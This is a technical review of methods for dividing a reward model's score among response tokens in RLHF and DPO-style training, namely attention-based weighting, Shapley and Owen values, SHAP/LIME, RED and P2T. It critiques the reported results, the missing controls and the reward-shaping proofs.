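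|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.20 | 5.47 | 9.92 | 33.60 | 6.78 | 37.57 |
| DPO | 22.88 | 6.54 | 38.54 | 49.02 | 6.73 | 53.98 |
| SimPO | 32.26 | 6.13 | 47.01 | 56.79 | 6.51 | 54.94 |
| AttentionPO | 21.55 | 6.52 | 49.72 | 60.77 | 7.19 | 52.06 |

AttentionPO had the best average rank among 13 training methods on both models. Its results against DPO alone are mixed. On the basic model, it gained 11 points on Arena-Hard and nothing on AlpacaEval or MT-Bench. On the Instruct model, it gained almost 12 points on AlpacaEval but lost about 2 on Arena-Hard. On a third model, built from Mistral 7B, it beat DPO on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard but lost on MT-Bench. MT-Bench is the weakest evidence of the three because Meng and colleagues found that it separates methods poorly.

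Length may explain part of the Arena-Hard gain on the basic model. AttentionPO's answers averaged 1,157 tokens there, against 921 for DPO, and Arena-Hard has no length penalty. Huang and colleagues rule out verbosity as the explanation because the untrained model wrote even longer answers and did badly. That shows length alone isn't enough to win, but it could still have given AttentionPO an advantage over DPO. On AlpacaEval, the same model beat DPO before the adjustment for length (20.23 to 17.70) and fell behind it afterwards.

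A larger problem is that the two methods used different training settings. Huang and colleagues reused DPO and SimPO models from Meng and colleagues, who had tuned DPO over $\beta$ values from 0.01 to 0.1 and updated the model after every 128 pairs. AttentionPO used a $\beta$ of 0.005 and updated after every 32 pairs, so it made about four times as many updates on the same amount of data. The smaller batches may not have helped, since Meng and colleagues generally got the best results with 128. But $\beta$ can matter a great deal. When Dutulescu and colleagues lowered it from 0.1 to 0.002 with their token weights unchanged, the average score over 11 benchmarks rose from 41.99 to 47.82. In the same experiments, ordinary DPO did best near 0.02 and lost almost all its performance at 0.002. The AttentionPO experiments can't show whether a lower $\beta$ would have helped or hurt DPO on the Llama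 models.

The paper's repeat evaluations gave nearly the same scores. They measure the noise in sampling and judging the answers, but not how much the results would vary if the models were retrained.

### Changing where the weights come from

The comparisons between versions of AttentionPO are more informative, because most of them change little besides the weights. All of these are for the Instruct model:

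| Source of the weights | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention (AttentionPO) | 60.77 | 7.19 | 52.06 |
| The same, without the first-token reset | 61.14 | 6.93 | 51.64 |
| Attention traced through all layers | 54.84 | 6.71 | 48.23 |
| Importance scores written by the model | 57.95 | 6.89 | 61.41 |
| The basic model's attention | 48.54 | 6.99 | 45.71 |

The best evidence that the weights matter comes from using one model's attention to weight tokens for another. With the basic model's attention, the Instruct model scored 12 points lower on AlpacaEval, which put it back at DPO's level. The Instruct model's attention raised the basic model's score from 21.55 to 26.97 on AlpacaEval and from 49.72 to 58.21 on Arena-Hard. Huang and colleagues conclude that a stronger model's attention makes better weights. A stronger model may well attend to more relevant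 tokens. But the other model's weights might also have been more or less concentrated on a few tokens, which could change the results regardless of which tokens they were.

Other results make precise weights look less important. Without the reset, the first token keeps about 8% of the total weight, though it is usually a poor indicator of quality. Removing the reset made almost no difference on AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard. Attention rollout, which traces attention back through all the layers, did worse than using the last layer alone. Yet the paper cites earlier work in which attention combined across layers matched known token importance better than raw attention did. If that also holds for this judge, rollout produced a worse model even though its weights were more faithful.

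The researchers also tested attention from layers 1, 8, 16, 24 and 32. The last layer did best, but the first layer beat the middle ones, which is odd if the weights are supposed to reflect a judgement of the response's quality. In the first layer, each position's vector contains only its own token, so attention can depend on which words are present and how far away they are, but hardly on whether the response is good. Some of AttentionPO's benefit may therefore come from favouring certain kinds of words.

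Importance scores written by the model also worked well. The model split each response into parts and rated each part from 1 to 5. It often failed to reproduce the response accurately, which left only 10,111 usable training pairs out of about 60,000. To compensate, the researchers trained for five rounds instead of one. This version beat attention by 9 points on Arena-Hard and scored within 3 points of it on AlpacaEval. The smaller dataset and extra rounds make the comparison hard to interpret, but the results show that attention is not the only usable source of token weights.

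### The missing controls

The most useful missing experiment is AttentionPO with equal weights, which is DPO at AttentionPO's settings. Another would shuffle each response's weights among its tokens to test whether it matters which tokens get the large weights. Two other token-weighting papers report similar controls, though neither used attention.

*Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) weights each token by how strongly it affects the model's next prediction, and favours tokens near the middle of the response. Replacing these weights with equal ones lowered scores in all six test categories, by 1.4 to 6.8 points, and random weights lowered them further. Dutulescu and colleagues reduce the penalty on a rejected token when penalising it would also work against the preferred response. At a $\beta$ of 0.002, their method scored 47.82 on average,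 compared with 45.73 when every rejected token's penalty was reduced equally and 44.46 with random weights. DPO collapses at that setting, and most of the recovery came from weakening the penalty overall, while choosing the right tokens added about 2 points. Random weights did worse than equal ones in both papers, so beating random weights alone is weak evidence that a weighting method works.

Better benchmark scores also don't show that the weights identify the tokens behind a preference. Li and colleagues give more weight to content that the two responses share, reasoning that it is likely to answer the question. In a rejected response, this increases the penalty on some of the correct content that Dutulescu and colleagues try to protect. Yet both methods beat DPO in their own experiments. Such gains also don't always carry over to other set-ups. Yang and colleagues' method beat DPO in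 their paper but barely improved on the untrained models when Huang and colleagues retrained it.

The AttentionPO paper also doesn't report how often the judge picked the response that the training data marks as better. When the judge picks the other response, its attention may reflect reasons for the wrong verdict, but the method still uses the weights. The method also averages the two passes when swapping the responses changes the verdict.

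### "True", "Neutral" and "No"

Huang and colleagues list the tokens with the highest average weights. In the basic model's preferred responses, these include "True" (0.124), "Neutral" (0.118), "False" (0.102), "No" (0.099) and "Yes" (0.059). "(Note" tops the Instruct model's list, which also includes "YES", "False" and the beginnings of negations such as "doesn't" and "wouldn't". They describe seven of the basic model's top ten as words of binary judgement, and hypothesize that the judge attends to these words because they matter to the quality of the response. This is plausible for some tasks. If a prompt asks for the sentiment of a sentence, "Neutral" may be the whole answer, and the comparison may depend on whether it is correct.

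Alternatively, a model about to give a verdict may attend to words that resemble verdicts, whether or not they made the response better. For each model, seven of the top ten tokens are the same in preferred and rejected responses, as this explanation would predict. The overlap isn't decisive, though, because "True" can be the right answer to one question and the wrong answer to another. The first layer's good results also fit this explanation, since attention there responds mainly to the words themselves.

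The list may also reflect response length more than either explanation. Weights sum to 1 within each response, so the average token has a weight of 0.2 in a five-token answer and 0.004 in one of 250 tokens. Words that mostly occur in short answers, such as "True" and "Neutral", will therefore rank high even if the judge gives them no special attention. The most extreme case is "Ye", which averages 0.82 in the basic model's rejected responses, probably because it appears in answers of only a few tokens. Multiplying each weight by the length of its response before averaging would remove this effect. The researchers could have separated the other two explanations by changing "True" to "False" in some responses and checking whether the judge changed its verdict.

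## The case for measuring each token's effect on the reward

Developers can test which words affected a reward model's score instead of inferring it from the model's attention. Because they have the model, they can remove or replace a word, score the response again and see how far the score moves. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) states that, in reinforcement learning generally, the credit for an action should reflect its causal effect on the total reward.

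Measured effects can be negative, so measuring them can show that "dull" lowered the reward even in a review that scored well overall. This takes a lot of computation, because each altered version of a response needs its own score and even a short response has a huge number of possible versions. The methods differ mainly in which versions they score and how they avoid scoring the rest.

### Dividing a score between two phrases

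The simplest method is to remove one piece of text at a time and measure the change in score, but these changes need not add up to the full score. Suppose a response consists of two phrases, A and B, and the reward model gives 0 with neither phrase, 1 with A alone, 2 with B alone and 5 with both. Removing A from the full response lowers the score by 3 and removing B lowers it by 4, which makes 7 points of credit for a score of 5. Adding each phrase to an empty response instead gives credits of 1 and 2, for a total of only 3. Neither total is 5 because the phrases together score 2 points more than the sum of their separate scores, and removal counts those 2 points twice while addition omits them.

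The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, solves this by averaging each phrase's contribution over the orders in which the phrases could be added. If A comes first, it adds 1 point and B then adds 4. If B comes first, it adds 2 and A then adds 3. A's average is 2 and B's is 3, which add up to 5, with the shared 2 points split equally between them.

For a response with $N$ pieces, let $v(S)$ be the score when only the pieces in the set $S$ are present. The Shapley value of piece $i$ is

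$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracketed term is how much piece $i$ adds to the score when it joins the pieces already there. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those pieces come before it. The credits add up to the full score (if the empty response counts as 0), a piece that never changes the score gets no credit, and two pieces that always contribute equally get equal credit. This is the only rule that has these properties and also ensures that, when two scores are summed, each piece's credit is the sum of its credits under the two scores. Attention weights guarantee only that the credits add up to the full score, and only after rescaling.

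These properties concern how to divide the scores $v(S)$, whatever those scores are. They don't guarantee that a reward model's score for a partial response is meaningful, which is the weak point of the approach.

### From Shapley values to token rewards

*SCAR* turns this rule into a training method. To score a subset of the response's pieces, it keeps them in their original places, replaces the others with blank spaces, and runs the reward model on the result. Each piece's Shapley value then becomes a reward at that piece's last token. A setting between 0 and 1 mixes these rewards with the usual reward at the end, as $\beta$ does in ABC, and PPO trains the policy on the mixture. As in ABC, the rewards add up to the original score and leave the best policy unchanged.

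The score's arbitrary zero point still affects SCAR's credits somewhat, because SCAR defines the value of the empty response as 0. If the reward model scored every non-empty response 10 points higher, the credits for phrases A and B would rise from 2 and 3 to 7 and 8. But both phrases gain the same amount, so B stays 1 point ahead. Under ABC, most of the extra points would go to whichever phrase had more attention.

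An exact calculation needs a score for every combination of pieces. If each token is a piece, that means 1,024 scores for a ten-token response and about 9 quadrillion for a 53-token one, the length of the summaries in SCAR's experiments. SCAR therefore uses larger pieces for longer responses: tokens in very short ones, grammatical phrases identified by a parser in medium-length ones, and sentences in long ones.

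SCAR also replaces the Shapley value with the Owen value, which takes less computation because it arranges the pieces in groups. In the film review, "The acting is superb" and "but the plot is dull" could be two groups. To find the credit for "superb", SCAR tries different subsets of its group, but includes or leaves out the other group as a whole. The number of scores needed grows with the square of the number of pieces instead of doubling with each new piece. Owen values still add up to the full score, but they usually differ somewhat from Shapley values because the calculation skips most of the combinations.

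### SCAR against attention

SCAR's developers compared it with the sparse reward, the uniform split and ABC. They took the film-review and dialogue tasks from Chan and colleagues' code. They had difficulty reproducing the summarisation results, so they switched to another team's code for that task, with a language model and a reward model of 1 billion parameters each. The reward model matched people's choices about 74% of the time.

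| Task | Sparse reward | Uniform split | ABC | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 6.86 ± 0.86 | 7.73 ± 0.02 | 8.48 ± 1.60 | 9.27 ± 0.00 |
| Summaries | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 1.68 ± 0.02 | 2.85 ± 0.21 | 4.35 ± 0.11 |
| Dialogue | 6.93 ± 0.00 | 6.17 ± 0.00 | 6.59 ± 0.01 | 7.31 ± 0.01 |

These are average rewards on test prompts after training, over five runs. The ABC figures come from *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025), a later account of the same experiments.

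SCAR came first on every task, but the strength of the evidence varies. On film reviews, ABC's results varied so much that its range includes SCAR's average. The evidence is clearest on summaries, where SCAR's gain over the sparse reward was more than twice ABC's. In dialogue, SCAR was the only dense reward to beat the sparse one. Separate PPO runs normally differ by more than 0.01, so the tiny spreads in the dialogue row are puzzling and a poor guide to how repeatable the differences are.

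The dialogue results also reverse the order that Chan's team found, where ABC and the uniform split both comfortably beat the sparse reward. Chan's figures were averages over all of training, while the dialogue results are from the end of training. Models trained with the sparse reward may have learned slowly but finished well, in which case both results could be right.

Language models then judged about 1,000 outputs per task. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose SCAR's summaries over ABC's 60.3% of the time and over the sparse-reward model's 61.2%. In dialogue, GPT-4 Turbo chose SCAR's responses over ABC's 54.9% of the time and over the sparse-reward model's 56.3%. With that many comparisons, the margin of error is about 3 points, so SCAR's lead over ABC in dialogue is small but probably real. Gemini's choices also suggest that ABC's summaries were hardly better than the sparse-reward model's, although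 the reward model had scored ABC's much higher.

*SCAR* also reports that 1,000 training steps on the summaries took 48 GPU hours when the method measured each token's effect, and 7 when it measured each phrase's. The two versions reached similar rewards, so at least on this task, measuring phrases was as useful as measuring tokens, though each version was run only once. The token version gained less reward per GPU hour than ABC, while the phrase version gained more than any of the baselines in the same time.

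SCAR's results don't show that its advantage came from identifying the right words. SCAR differs from ABC in at least three ways: it measures effects on the reward, allows negative rewards, and delivers rewards phrase by phrase. In SCAR's own illustration, ABC also put much of the reward on the closing full stop. As in the ABC experiments, a run with shuffled credits would have tested whether the choice of words mattered.

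The method has since spread to other kinds of training. *SSVPO* (Li et al., 2026), for example, applies Shapley credit to the steps of a reasoning model's solution.

### SHAP and LIME against attention

Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, tested two standard attribution methods in place of attention. Both hide various sets of tokens, score what remains, and fit a simple formula to the scores:

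$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if token $i$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden, so $\phi_i$ is the average amount the token adds to the score. LIME gives the most weight to versions that closely resemble the original text. SHAP sets the weights so that the $\phi_i$ are Shapley values.

Koo's team converted these values into positive shares with the softmax function, then multiplied the reward model's score by those shares to get each token's reward. The conversion removes the values' signs, which were a main reason for preferring attributions to attention.

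In the film review from the first section, "superb" had an effect of +1.2 on the score, "but" −0.1, "dull" −1.4 and the full stop 0. The softmax over these four tokens alone gives shares of 0.61, 0.17, 0.05 and 0.18. With a score of 0.4, "dull" gets a small positive reward despite its negative effect, and the full stop gets more than "but" or "dull". The order is still sensible, because the most helpful word gets the most. But if the zero point moves so that the same review scores −0.6, "superb" gets the largest penalty, −0.36, and "dull" gets the smallest.

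The softmax also flattens the differences. A token with an effect of +1.2 gets only 3.3 times the share of a token with no effect. In a long response where most effects are near zero, the split is close to uniform.

| Reward | Helpfulness: score | Helpfulness: win rate | UltraFeedback: score | UltraFeedback: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 5.94 | 48.7% | 4.35 | 57.6% |
| Attention (ABC) | 6.24 | 51.4% | 4.42 | 61.4% |
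| SHAP | 5.91 | 54.0% | 4.46 | 53.8% |
| LIME | 5.86 | 54.4% | 4.46 | 59.2% |
| SHAP and LIME, tuned mix | 6.58 | 56.3% | 4.51 | 64.8% |

The first two columns of results use a 7-billion-parameter language model and the same Anthropic helpfulness comparisons that Chan's team used. The other two use a 3-billion-parameter model and UltraFeedback, a larger collection of AI judgements. The score comes from the reward model. The win rate, adjusted for length, is how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the trained model's answers on AlpacaEval to those of the same model before reinforcement learning.

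Neither approach is consistently better. On the helpfulness data, attention earned the higher reward, but SHAP and LIME had slightly better win rates. Koo and colleagues take this as a sign that explanation-based rewards are less prone to over-optimisation. On UltraFeedback, by contrast, SHAP earned slightly more reward than attention, but its win rate was 7.6 points lower, and it did worse than the sparse reward. The team give only one margin of error for a win rate, about 4 points on part of the benchmark. The win-rate gap on the helpfulness data is smaller than that and could easily be noise, while the gap on UltraFeedback probably isn't.

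Among the UltraFeedback models, the only ones tested on MT-Bench, SHAP scored highest at 7.81, compared with 7.28 for attention. Meng and colleagues' doubts about this benchmark apply here too.

These results are weaker evidence against attributions than they seem, because the softmax had discarded so much of the information. But they are the best available test of attributions used exactly as ABC uses attention, and in them attributions had no general advantage.

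The tuned mix of SHAP and LIME did better, beating attention on every measure in the table. Koo's team set how much of the reward should follow SHAP, how much should follow LIME and how much should stay unshaped. They used Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose which setting to try next, and looked for the mix with the highest validation reward over 25 short training runs. Attention alone kept a fixed setting copied from Chan's team, so part of the gain may come from the tuning. Adding attention to the mix as a third source lowered every result, including the helpfulness score, which fell from 6.58 to 5.74. If attention was harmful, a successful search would have given it a weight of zero. The team conclude that 25 trials were too few for the larger search.

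Like ABC, SHAP and LIME greatly reduced the value network's error, which again suggests that the improvement came more from the dense reward than from the choice of tokens.

### Scoring the response as it grows

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, avoid hiding words altogether. They score the response after every token and credit each token with the change:

$$\tilde r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{\le t-1})$$

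Here $R(x, y_{\le t})$ is the reward model's score for the prompt $x$ and the response up to token $t$. These scores take little extra compute because the reward model already computes a vector for every token, so the layer that normally scores the last one can score all of them in the same pass.

Suppose the reward model gives the film review 0.5 after "The acting is", 1.6 after "superb", 1.4 after "but", still 1.4 after "the plot is", 0.3 after "dull" and 0.4 at the full stop. RED gives "superb" +1.1, "but" −0.2, "dull" −1.1 and the full stop +0.1. The changes across the whole response add up to the final score minus the score of the prompt alone, because the intermediate scores cancel. The prompt's score doesn't depend on the response, so subtracting it doesn't change which policy is best. Taking differences also removes the problem of the arbitrary zero, since a constant added to every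 score cancels.

RED's credit is one term in the Shapley average, the one for the order in which the words were written. In the two-phrase example, A would get 1 and B would get 4, so all the extra value from combining them goes to B, which came second. This may be reasonable, because the language model generated B after A, and adding B at that point did raise the score by 4.

In question answering, the results favoured RED over attention by a wide margin. These are average rewards on test prompts:

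| Language model | Before training | Sparse reward | ABC | RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | −1.85 | 1.46 | −0.43 | 3.48 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 2.51 | 3.97 | 2.48 | 5.63 |

ABC did worse than the sparse reward in both cases, and training Llama 3 with it brought no improvement. With the older LLaMA, GPT-4 also rated RED much better than the sparse reward. The RED model beat the untrained one in 59.5% of cases and lost in 20.5%, while the sparse-reward model won 33.5% and lost 31.5%. With Llama 3, RED won 44.5% and lost 31.5%, while the sparse reward won 38.0% and lost 25.5%. RED's wins exceeded its losses by 13 points, compared with 12.5 for the sparse reward, so by GPT-4's ratings it was hardly an improvement.

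The differences were smaller on summaries. RED scored slightly higher than the sparse reward with both models, and ABC scored slightly lower. With Llama 3, GPT-4 preferred each method's summaries to the untrained model's between 78.5% and 79.0% of the time.

RED's gains were also smaller with RLOO, a simpler algorithm than PPO. RLOO compares each response with others to the same prompt and uses no value network. Li and colleagues also tested redistributing the scores of two models at once, one for helpfulness and one for harm. This usually made responses more helpful and less harmful, but with RLOO they became more helpful and considerably more harmful.

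Li's team suggest that ABC failed because attention did not capture the reward model's true credits and so misled the language model. Inaccuracy alone is unlikely to be the cause, because RED still beat the sparse reward in one of their own experiments when they added random noise to every token's reward. The noise was as large as the normal variation between the rewards in a response, and they corrected the last reward to keep the total the same. But random errors cancel out over many responses. Attention could do more damage than noise of the same size if it were wrong in the same way every time, for example by always rewarding the last few tokens.

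### Estimating every token's effect in one pass

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, define a token's effect as the change in reward when a neutral "null" token takes its place. Their method is called P2T, short for process-to-token. Let $e_i$ be the vector that represents token $i$ at the reward model's input, $e_\varnothing$ the vector for the null token, and $E$ the whole sequence of vectors. The effect is

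$$I_i = R(E) - R(E_{i \leftarrow \varnothing})$$

where the arrow means that $e_\varnothing$ has replaced $e_i$. Measuring this exactly takes one pass through the reward model per token, so P2T estimates it from the gradient, the slope of the reward with respect to each number in the input:

$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} R(E)^\top (e_i - e_\varnothing)$$

This estimate multiplies the slope of the reward at the current token's vector by the distance to the null token's vector. One forward and one backward pass give the slopes for every token at once, so a response of 1,000 tokens needs no more passes than one of 10. The estimate assumes that the reward changes linearly between the two vectors, which is reasonable for a small change but less reasonable for replacing a whole word.

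Wu's team tested P2T on mathematical reasoning, not on preferences. They started from the step scores of process reward models. Every token receives the score of its step, $R_s$, plus a bonus according to its share of the total influence in that step:

$$r_i = R_s + \eta\, w_i R_s, \qquad w_i = \frac{|I_i|}{\sum_j |I_j|}$$

The default for $\eta$ is 0.5. P2T uses the size of each effect and ignores its sign, a choice its developers tested separately. They keep $R_s$ as a base for every token because the gradient estimates can be noisy. GRPO then adds these token rewards to its usual advantage.

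On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model trained for mathematics, GRPO with rewards for correct final answers reached an average accuracy of 48.0% over seven benchmarks. Adding the step scores raised this to 50.6%, and dividing them among tokens with P2T raised it to 53.8%. More than half of the improvement therefore came from dividing the scores within steps, not from the extra reward model. P2T improved on ordinary GRPO for every model and benchmark in the main comparison, with average gains of 2.5 to 9.4 points. With P2T, a smaller model matched GRPO's best accuracy on one competition benchmark in a quarter to a third as many training steps.

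P2T also did better than two other methods of obtaining token rewards. In a test on mathematics and programming, it averaged 40.7%. SPRO, which derives token rewards from changes in the language model's own probabilities, averaged 38.4%, and PRIME, which keeps training a reward model alongside the language model, averaged 36.0%. This is evidence that measuring each token's effect can help, but the test did not include attention, so it doesn't show whether measured effects help more than attention would.

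The formula apparently added 3.2 points of accuracy, which is surprising because it changes the rewards so little. The shares $w_i$ sum to 1 within a step, so in a step of 50 tokens the average token's reward rises by only 1%. Even a token with a fifth of the total influence gets 10% more. Doubling or halving the default $\eta$ changed accuracy by no more than 0.6 points. The results table doesn't report the spread between training runs, which would help judge how much of the gain was chance.

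### Scoring text with holes in it

The main objection to all these methods is that the altered text is unlike anything the reward model learned from. The model was trained on people's comparisons of complete responses, which didn't include text like "The acting is ___ but the plot is dull" or a sentence that stops after "but". It may score such text low because the text is broken, and the attribution will then count the drop in score as the missing word's contribution.

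The two-phrase example shows how this distorts the credit. Suppose B makes sense alone, but A alone is an ungrammatical fragment, so the reward model takes off 2 points. A alone now scores −1 instead of 1, and the other scores stay the same. A's credit falls from 2 to 1 and B's rises from 3 to 4, only because A reads badly without B. The full response and its score haven't changed. In the same way, a word such as "is" could get credit for holding a sentence together, whatever the sentence says. The credits would not change if both phrases lost the same number of points, so the distortion comes from unequal deductions.

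SCAR's developers acknowledge that their method depends on the reward model being able to score partial text. They write that, ideally, the language model would fill the gaps many times and $v(S)$ would be the average score of the completed responses. The reward model would then score only normal text, but each combination would need many new completions, so they used blank spaces instead. The ideal version would also give "dull" little blame if the language model usually replaced it with another complaint.

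Wu and colleagues measured how much the choice of replacement matters. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four different null tokens and kept everything else the same:

| Null token | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Padding token | 53.8% |
| Average of all the vectors in the vocabulary | 52.5% |
| Vector of zeros | 51.4% |
| End-of-turn token | 50.3% |
| Step scores only, no division among tokens | 50.6% |

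The choice of null token made a difference of 3.5 points, slightly more than the full gain from dividing each step's score among its tokens. With the worst null token, P2T did no better than giving every token in a step the same reward. Wu's team explain the ranking by how neutral each replacement is. The padding token is a real token that almost never appears inside a solution. The reward model has never received the average vector or the zero vector as an input. The end-of-turn token marks a finished response, so putting it in the middle of a solution adds information relevant to the judgement instead of removing some.

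That explanation is plausible, but they chose the padding token by its training results and explained the ranking afterwards. They did not check independently which null token gives the most accurate effects. Still, the result is some of the better evidence that it matters how credit is divided among tokens. All four versions used the same reward model, formula and amount of bonus, and differed only in which tokens got the bonus and how concentrated it was. If the division didn't matter, the four versions should have performed about equally.

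RED's partial responses look more natural because each is the beginning of a real response, but Lambert's warning about responses cut off partway applies to them directly. The reward model learned only from complete responses, and nothing in its training makes its score for "The acting is superb but" a sensible forecast of the final score.

Nath, Bagheri Garakani and colleagues (2026), in *Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization*, go further, saying that standard preference reward models can't score partial responses properly. They developed their method mainly for a task where fragments are normal input. A language model rewrites a shopper's request as a search query, and the reward is how highly a search engine ranks the right products, on a scale from 0 to 1. "Blue midi dress", for example, is a good query with or without the words around it. With a 7-billion-parameter model, crediting each phrase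 with an average of its effects on the reward raised the ranking score from 0.418 under GRPO to 0.522.

Even here, the fragments had to make sense. The method normally removes words only from the ends, so the remaining phrases are always adjacent. Allowing gaps in the middle lowered performance to 0.113, compared with 0.782 for the best setting in the same tests. A reward model trained on fluent answers could well be as sensitive as the search engine to how the text is cut up. SCAR does leave gaps in the middle and still trained good models, so the damage is evidently not always that severe.

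In a second task, the language model summarised customers' preferences and a Bradley–Terry reward model supplied most of the reward. The method's lead over GRPO was modest, with a win rate of 49.1% against 42.5%. This task is closer to ordinary preference training than the search task. However, the pieces were whole sentences, which a reward model can probably score more sensibly than isolated phrases.

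Nath and colleagues also compared their measured credits with attention by running each phrase through the search engine alone and checking how well each method's credits matched the results. The correlation was 0.289 for the measured credits and 0.078 for attention, which did no better than a simple count of how distinctive each word is. The comparison favours their method, because a phrase's performance alone is one of the numbers used to calculate its measured credit. That performance also leaves out what the phrase contributes in combination with others, which may be why even the measured credits match it only loosely.

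## The case that the split need not be faithful

Chan et al. and *SCAR* disagree about which tokens should get the reward, but both offer a proof that the choice can't change the best policy. If the proofs hold, a split can be safe without being faithful. It could follow attention weights, Shapley values or random numbers, and training would still aim at the same language model.

A simple form of the result is true. If every response keeps its total reward, every policy keeps its average reward. However, Chan's proof of the result doesn't work. The result also concerns only the goal of training, but the split affects the steps the algorithm takes towards that goal.

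### Extra rewards that cancel out

Both proofs start from a theorem about adding rewards to a task. Rewards added carelessly can change what an agent learns to do. Klassen's (2016) slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, earning the reward again on every lap.

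Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add this reward to the step from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The same policies are then best with or without the extra reward. They also proved that no other form of extra reward is guaranteed to have this property without further knowledge of the task. For the bicycle, the potential might rise by 3 with each stretch of road nearer the goal. Riding towards the goal then earns 3 points per stretch, riding away loses 3, and a full circle adds up to zero.

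The proof is easiest to follow without discounting, which is the usual case in RLHF. Over a whole episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1)$$

The starting state is the same for every policy, so $\Phi(s_1)$ can't change how policies rank. The final state does depend on the policy, so Klassen's version of the theorem adds the condition that, in the undiscounted case, the potential must be zero at the end. The extra rewards then add up to $-\Phi(s_1)$ whatever the agent does.

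### The gap in ABC's proof

Chan and colleagues' Proposition 3.1 states that a language model that is optimal for the ABC reward is also optimal for the original reward. The proposition concerns a version of ABC that adds the attention-based rewards on top of the usual reward at the end, without the mixing setting $\beta$. As the potential, the proof uses the response's score $R$ multiplied by the share of attention on the tokens written so far:

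$$\Phi(s_t) = R \sum_{k<t} \alpha_k$$

Writing token $t$ raises this potential by $\alpha_t R$, which is exactly the token's reward under ABC.

But the theorem requires $\Phi$ to depend only on the current state, and here both $R$ and the attention weights are computed from the finished response. Suppose the language model has written "The acting is superb". If it continues with "but the plot is dull", the score is 0.4 and the first four words might have 0.25 of the attention, which gives a potential of 0.1. If it continues with "and so is the plot", the score might be 3 and their share of the attention 0.6, so the same state would need a potential of 1.8 instead.

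Chan's team define the finished response as the one the language model would produce from the current state. If the model always picks its most likely token, that is a single text. But the theorem requires comparing each token with the alternatives, and every alternative leads to another finished response with its own score and attention weights.

The proof also omits the condition that the potential must be zero at the final state. The attention shares sum to 1, so the potential there is $R$. This omission is serious for text because a language model can produce a given text in only one way, by writing its tokens in order. The running total of any per-token reward is therefore a function of the text so far, and without the condition it qualifies as a potential.

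Finding a potential isn't enough to make a bonus harmless. If each exclamation mark earns a bonus of 1 point, the number of exclamation marks so far is a potential whose changes are exactly the bonuses. Yet the best policy would now fill its responses with exclamation marks. Requiring the potential to be zero at the final state rules this out, since the last step would have to take all the bonuses back. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that the total from potential-based rewards depends only on the start, the end and the length of an episode. In text generation, the end is the complete response, so a potential that isn't zero there can reward anything in it.

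ABC's results also show that its reward isn't shaping in Ng's sense. A true shaping reward has the same total for every policy, so a language model trained on it alone would have nothing to learn. If ABC's reward were shaping, this would happen at $\beta = 1$, where only the attention-based rewards remain. Chan's team note in their appendix that Proposition 3.1 doesn't hold there. Yet this may have been the best setting on the film reviews. The model could learn from the attention-based rewards because they add up to the score.

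Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, puts ABC in a separate category because it redistributes an existing reward instead of adding a new one. The shaping theorem therefore doesn't automatically apply to ABC, which needs its own proof. Bahrpeyma cites Chan's paper as an example of a method with such a proof, but also warns that the usual argument doesn't cover potentials that depend on information unavailable at the time of the step, and ABC's potential does.

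### Equal totals are enough

A simpler argument restores the result. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) calls two versions of a task return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return from the start in both. The two versions therefore have the same best policies. The rewards may depend on the whole history of the episode, so the argument needs no potential.

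Let $w_t(y)$ be the share of the score that token $t$ receives in response $y$. If the shares in each response sum to 1, then for any policy $\pi$

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t w_t(y)\,R(y)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(y)\big]$$

The best policy is therefore the same, as is the ranking of the others. *SCAR*'s proof begins with potential-based shaping but establishes this equality of totals. The proof includes the KL penalty, which is the same on both sides. The argument also covers ABC at $\beta = 1$, where Chan's own proof fails.

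Nothing in it depends on how the shares are chosen. They could be random, equal, or concentrated on the commas, and some could even be negative. Chan's result is therefore not evidence that attention weights identify the right tokens, and *SCAR*'s is not evidence that Shapley values do.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues conclude that learning works even with a poor split, though a good one makes it much faster. Li and colleagues make the same point about RED. Some methods for games and robots hardly try to find the important steps in an episode. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one such method, IRCR, which gives every step an equal share of the return. Another, RRD, learns rewards for individual steps by making a random selection of them account for the full return.

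The totals do have to match. *RREDCoT* (2026), which redistributes rewards among segments of a reasoning model's solution, requires this. It reports that several GRPO variants reweight tokens without meeting this requirement and so change which policy is best.

The version of ABC in Proposition 3.1 also breaks it. That version counts the score twice, once through attention and again at the end, for a total of $2R$. Doubling the score wouldn't change which policy is best if the score were the only reward, but RLHF also subtracts a KL penalty, which is not doubled. Doubling the score therefore has the same effect as halving the penalty.

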